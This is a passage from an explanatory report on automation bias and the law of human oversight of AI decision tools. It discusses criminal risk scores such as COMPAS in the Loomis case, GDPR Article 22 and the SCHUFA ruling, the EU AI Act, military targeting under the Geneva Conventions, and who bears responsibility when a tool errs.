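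Dissent also has to reach someone who can act on it. After the British inquiry into the Iraq war criticised groupthink, the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook that encourages everyone involved in an operation to challenge the plan. Such encouragement would not have helped in Kabul, where a warning about children did not reach the strike team in time.

The evidence that training helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but their knowledge of AI did not explain the difference. Practice at the task seems more promising than general lessons about AI, since people who can do a task well can recognise more of the tool's mistakes. Patriot missile crews, for example, needed practice at spotting false alarms. Militaries already use role-playing exercises to teach officers to question assumptions,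 and these could include a convincing but wrong recommendation from a tool.

Planting errors would let an agency give staff practice at catching them and measure how many they catch. Airport security already does something similar by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then telling screeners what they missed. When real errors are rare, one planted error in every 50 cases would give an officer a reason to keep looking. If staff catch half of the planted errors, the margin of error on that rate is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 planted errors and about 22 with 20.

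The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because people who catch swapped digits may miss a misleading omission. An agency should also track how often staff reject correct recommendations, since the test could make them suspicious of everything. In targeting, errors should be planted only in exercises, because missing one in a real operation could kill someone.

People can't catch a system's errors if their workload leaves no time to check its outputs. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends preserving enough time for deliberation, letting users cross-check an output against another source, and making sure they can disregard it. It adds that "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

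A limit on cases per hour would make that recommendation enforceable. If a proper check takes five minutes, an officer can do at most 12 an hour, and an agency that wants 120 an hour needs ten officers. Evidence that workload and time pressure make errors worse supports a limit but doesn't establish a safe number. A limit would also delay decisions, and some defendants may be in jail while they wait for a judge to review their cases carefully.

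### When the pair beats both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences using Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average results divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Neither explaining the AI's output nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference.

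That last comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the better of two measured scores is often partly due to luck. Who was better to begin with matters more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city predicted misconduct less well than the tool, so they were more like the people reading hotel reviews.

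In October 2026 the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis*, drawing on 420 papers about generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. As before, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is a little worse than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. The update excludes simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to draft court orders than to tools like the PSA.

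This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. That doesn't establish that explanations help people catch errors, because making a good AI's advice more persuasive would have the same effect. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the work had better results on both comparisons. Both findings are exploratory, since the experiments differed in many other ways. Still, dividing the work makes sense where the parts really differ. For instance, software could search 55 pages for the date of a last payment, and a clerk could decide whether the document proves it.

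### A second AI as checker

If people are poor at spotting an AI's mistakes, another AI could check its output. Bansal and colleagues point out that even a less accurate partner can be valuable if its errors are independent of the other's, because it may catch mistakes the other misses.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and are each wrong in 10% of cases. A person reviews every case where they disagree. The share of cases in which both are wrong is

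e² + ρ × e(1 − e)

where e is the error rate and ρ the correlation between the two models' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Correlation of errors | Cases sent to a person | First model's errors among them | Errors that both models make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

An AI checker that makes the same errors as the system it checks will not catch them, and may do harm if officers take its agreement as confirmation. Models trained on similar data may well share errors. *AutoAnalysis* acknowledges this about the second AI it used to audit the first, although the two came from different model families. As with human reviewers, a checker with its own evidence, such as a new satellite image, is likely to be more useful than a more capable one that sees only what the first system saw.

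### What still works in secret, or in seconds

Secrecy and haste rule out different remedies. An officer who can't know how a watch-list works can still be told how old an entry is, and an agency can plant errors for officers to catch without revealing its criteria. But an explanation can't help an officer verify a flag if the officer isn't allowed to see the evidence behind it.

| Remedy | Evidence | If the method is secret | If there are only seconds |
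|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the user can check | Tested, promising | Only if the user may see the source | Only for simple facts |
| Deciding first, or a forced pause | Tested, mixed | Works | Fails |
| Questions and counter-evidence | Mostly proposed | Works if the warning reveals nothing secret | A short warning might work |
| Displayed confidence | Tested, mixed | Works | Works if simple |
| Displayed data age | Indirect | Works | Works if simple |
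| Planted errors | Used in airport screening | Works | Only as practice beforehand |
| Limit on cases per hour | Indirect | Works | Works if the institution sets the pace |
| Second AI with separate evidence | Reasoned case | Works if the checker has access | Works if it is fast |

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines need at least a little spare time, and suggest using them earlier in an operation. An air-defence crew with a missile apparently on its way can't stop to answer questions about its assumptions, but the officers who set the system's firing rules months earlier can. Most buildings on a target list don't need to be reviewed in a hurry, so giving reviewers another day may be the most effective remedy.

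## What does the law require of the human, and who answers for errors?

Most rules require a person to make the decision, and some add a warning about the tool. Lawmakers seldom require an agency to limit its reviewers' caseloads or to measure how many errors they catch. Protection for a defendant, or for a family living near a target, therefore depends on what the law expects the decision-maker to do and on who answers for a wrong decision.

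### A secret formula in Wisconsin

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high COMPAS scores on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

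Loomis argued that he could not check whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information, because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, keeps the weight of each factor a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times), and that the judge had seen the same report. Checking the answers lets a defendant catch a clerical error but not a flaw in the formula. If COMPAS gave arrests twice the weight they deserve, Loomis could not discover that by confirming that police had arrested him 12 times.

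The judges couldn't assess the formula either. The two sides disagreed even about how COMPAS used gender. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, yet the court rejected a brief from Northpointe. In a Kansas case described in Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing*, an appeals court cancelled a man's sentence because he had not seen his complete risk assessment and so could not challenge it. The two rulings may be compatible, since Loomis had seen his whole report and wanted the formula behind it.

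The Wisconsin court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor can a score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may use a score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, but that is hard to reconcile with the first limit, because diversion is itself a decision about whether to imprison someone.

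Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. It is hard to tell which a judge has done. The trial judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. That may well be true, but nobody could test it because the judge had seen the scores before choosing the sentence.

### Can a warning change the decision?

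Any Wisconsin sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge in writing that the developer keeps the method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The report must also state that nobody had yet tested the tool's accuracy on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

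Loomis's case gives reason to doubt that such warnings work. His report already stated that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them in ruling out probation.

Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis* (2017) predicted that the new warnings would fail too. They don't tell judges how serious the criticisms are, so a judge can't know how far to discount a score. Most judges also lack the knowledge to evaluate the tool. Official endorsements put pressure on them to use it, and so does the anchoring effect of having already seen a score. The article suggests stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods.

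*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed people's estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not whether they granted bail. Simpler language made no difference, and neither did telling people that the predictions had low accuracy. So judges might not decide differently even if they knew how serious the criticisms were.

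One version, which combined strong graphic warnings with feedback and rewards for correct answers, did make people follow the advice less. But people rejected the advice more often when it was closer to the truth, so the warning encouraged the wrong overrides.

The participants were not judges, and they heard no lawyers argue about the score. The written warnings could help in a real court in a way the experiment didn't test, because a defence lawyer can quote them and an appeal court can ask whether the judge respected the limits.

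### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automation more tightly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that this is a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

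The SCHUFA ruling (*OQ v Land Hessen*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person click "approve" after every score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but cited trade secrecy when she asked for the factors and their weights. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

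The court rejected this argument. According to the National Law Review, it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant had a poor score. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains that the judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

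Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. They include giving people meaningful information about the logic involved. The court left the German judges to decide whether national law provided a valid exception. In Wisconsin, by contrast, a secret score was allowed partly because the judge was free to disagree with it.

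The reasoning could apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw a parallel with AI systems that prepare decisions for people. A benefits office might break the rule if its staff stop payments almost every time a contractor's software flags fraud. The GDPR doesn't cover police and courts when they deal with crime, but a separate EU directive applies a similar ban to them.

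The ruling is hard to apply because the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. The agency that produces the score may not know in advance which it will be. Agreement rates don't show how much staff rely on a tool, because staff who act on 95 of 100 fraud flags might have stopped most of those payments anyway. An agency might also try to escape the ban by telling staff to reject one flag in five, which would add errors but no judgement.

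EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that a European Commission proposal would stop framing Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a later draft from the member states dropped this change.

### The AI Act names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include many that assess the risk of reoffending, screen people at borders or help judges interpret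 facts and law.

People can stay aware of a bias and still act on it. At West Point, cadets who knew more about AI followed its wrong advice about as often as those who knew less. Article 14 sets no maximum caseload and no minimum share of errors that people must catch, so an agency could teach its staff about automation bias and still give them four minutes per case.

The EU AI Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border agencies where this would be disproportionate. Requiring separate checks is sensible, since two-person crews working together in a flight simulator did no better than individuals.

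Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Parliament and member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts, policing and borders, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's right to know that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about you is also delayed.

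The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, such as a targeting system or an intelligence agency's watch-list. The EU court's 2022 ruling sets separate limits on passenger screening.

### What a commander must do

In war, the main duties come from the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards these duties as customary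 law, which binds every state.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so planners who select a building weeks in advance must do far more checking than a crew under attack.

Lawyers judge these decisions from the position of a reasonable commander at the time. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. When a commander acts on a system's recommendation, what the commander knew about the system matters, and so does whether it was reasonable to trust it for that target.

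Suppose a system identified vehicles correctly 95% of the time in desert tests, and a commander uses it in a crowded city. The law sets no maximum error rate, so the 95% figure alone doesn't make using the system lawful or unlawful. A commander who knows where the tests took place should look for other evidence. If superiors told the commander only that the system was "95% accurate", the commander may have acted reasonably, and the fault lies with the superiors.

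The ICRC considers it unlikely that a commander could meet the duty to assess all available information by relying on one system's output alone. A second source helps only if it is independent, so two screens that draw on the same outdated database count as one source. The legal standard could also weaken over time if judges look to what trained commanders normally do, and commanders normally trust the software. That trust may then start to look reasonable whether or not the software is reliable.

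### Can software decide what is excessive?

Armed forces have long used software to estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. A system that recommended whether those deaths were acceptable would go much further. It would have to apply a rule such as

approve if H ≤ w × A

where H is the expected civilian harm, A is the military advantage, and w is how much harm to accept for each unit of advantage. The law gives no value for w, nor a unit for measuring A. Four expected deaths might be excessive if a fuel depot is nearly empty but not if it supplies tomorrow's offensive.

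Critics argue that such a recommendation replaces the legal judgement a commander must make. Someone must either choose w before the software runs or let the software infer it from past strikes. In the first case, a programmer or policymaker has settled much of the question without seeing the target. In the second, the software measures how closely a strike resembles earlier ones, which may have been wrong, and could miss whatever makes the current one different. Critics add that weighing human lives is partly a moral judgement, which a person should make.

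Defenders reply that commanders have always relied on staff work. A general doesn't personally count the people in a building or calculate a bomb's blast radius, and usually has a lawyer's advice before approving a strike. This is a good defence of software that estimates H, but it is less convincing for software that judges the harm "not excessive". A commander can ask a lawyer what would change the advice, and the lawyer may admit to being unsure. The lawyer must also obey the law of war and can face punishment for breaking it.

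A commander who accepts a lawyer's one-word answer without asking for reasons has handed over the judgement, even though no software is involved. Armies can also fix the weight given to civilian deaths in advance without AI. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that their rules allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, which the Israeli military disputes. If officers treated such a limit as permission, nobody weighed the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military advantage. A safer tool would show commanders the casualty estimate, its uncertainty and the evidence behind it, and leave the judgement to them. The ICRC warns that the trend is instead towards single systems that merge many steps people used to take separately, so that the user decides only whether to trust the result.

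### What governments have promised

International texts on military AI now mention automation bias, but they require little of governments. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. One of its provisions is that states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

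A UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons went slightly further in a provisional text of May 2025, calling for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". An army can't detect the bias without measuring how its staff respond to wrong advice, so this could require more than a training course. However, the group deals with weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, so a decision support system that leaves the choice to an officer could fall outside any rules it produces.

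The United States and China have said even less about what the human must do. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that military decisions made with AI must always involve humans. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is involved in the decision, so even a binding version of Bessent's wording would allow almost any review, however brief.

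### Does human oversight make bad tools respectable?

Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that many oversight rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the rules give false reassurance, because agencies can adopt flawed tools on the assumption that a human will catch the mistakes. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility when the human misses them.

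There is good evidence that human oversight can make a tool seem more legitimate than it is. The Wisconsin court approved a formula it did not understand, partly because judges could overrule it. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, many people thought algorithmic decisions were as fair as human ones if a human had reviewed them even briefly. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that the human in the loop can be "ornamental", and that focusing on the final approval draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data.

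Green's claim about people's abilities is too sweeping as a general rule. The law students who tested the Los Angeles court assistant caught most of its mistakes, and some bail judges seem to have improved on their city's risk score. But most judges in that city did worse than the score, and participants in the drone experiment often switched from correct answers to a robot's random ones. People's ability to oversee a tool depends on the task, the time they have and the evidence they can see, so a law that assumes this ability will sometimes fail to protect anyone.

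Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to adopt an algorithm would first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say. If a tool is right 90% of the time and reviewers accept 95% of its good advice, they must correct 45% of its errors to be as accurate as the tool alone. If tests showed that they corrected only 20%, the agency could not honestly present them as a safeguard. The proposal is harder to apply to secret tools, although a judge or legislator with a security clearance could review the evidence.

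Another reason to keep a human is that people can question a judge or an official, give them a fact that is missing from the data and appeal against their reasons. This reason holds however many errors the judge or official catches. In Mississippi, a judge's order included invented plaintiffs, which its author had missed. The state's lawyers found them within two days because the order was public and they could compare it with the case file.

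This benefit shrinks when the human can't explain the output. If Loomis had asked the trial judge why his scores were so high, the judge could have pointed to his record but could not have explained how COMPAS weighed it. Secrecy therefore weakens the case for an answerable human, even one who is good at catching mistakes. The law has good reason to require someone who can answer questions, but it should not treat that person's presence as evidence that the tool is safe.

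### Who answers when the tool is wrong

Suppose a border agency expects an officer to check one flag every 30 seconds. She approves a mistaken flag, and an innocent traveller spends a week in detention. If the agency blames the software, it may fix the error, but nobody has to explain why the agency bought the tool or set that pace. If it dismisses the officer, her replacement will have the same 30 seconds per flag. If the agency itself has to pay compensation, it has a reason to hire more staff or slow down.

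Blaming the machine is the least satisfactory of these, because a court can't punish a program or make it compensate anyone. The ICRC insists that responsibility for legal judgements in war cannot pass from people to software. Sometimes a machine fails because its developer was careless, and then the developer should answer for the error. In the United States, however, a defence contractor can often avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

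In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at handling such an emergency.

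Similarly, two American federal judges issued rulings that contained invented material. Both traced the errors to junior staff using AI, but the judges' own review procedures had also failed.

Even so, operators shouldn't be excused automatically. An officer who has ten minutes, sees that the date of birth doesn't match and detains the traveller anyway deserves some of the blame. But if a careful person in the same position would have missed the error, the responsibility belongs to whoever set the pace, chose the data or bought the tool.

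Criminal law holds few people responsible when a military targeting tool is wrong. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, launching a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. An officer who sincerely believes a building is empty because a screen shows it as empty lacks that knowledge. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but usually only if a subordinate has committed one. A badly designed targeting process could therefore lead to many civilian deaths without anyone committing a war crime.

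Holding the organisation responsible avoids this problem, because it doesn't require proof of one person's guilty mind. Under international law, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and owes reparation for them. But victims struggle to enforce this, because governments control the evidence and foreign courts usually can't hear the claim. Victims of wrong court decisions also have few options. American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so a defendant with a faulty score normally has to appeal, which is of little use if nobody discovers the fault.

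Data protection law goes further by letting people claim compensation for breaches of the GDPR and letting regulators fine companies, although each EU country decides whether regulators can also fine public bodies. But taxpayers pay a public body's fines, and the managers who set an impossible workload may lose nothing. Organisations should therefore compensate victims without waiting for proof of individual fault, and then investigate managers as thoroughly as operators. This requires records of who set the caseload and who accepted the tool's error rate, as well as who clicked "approve".
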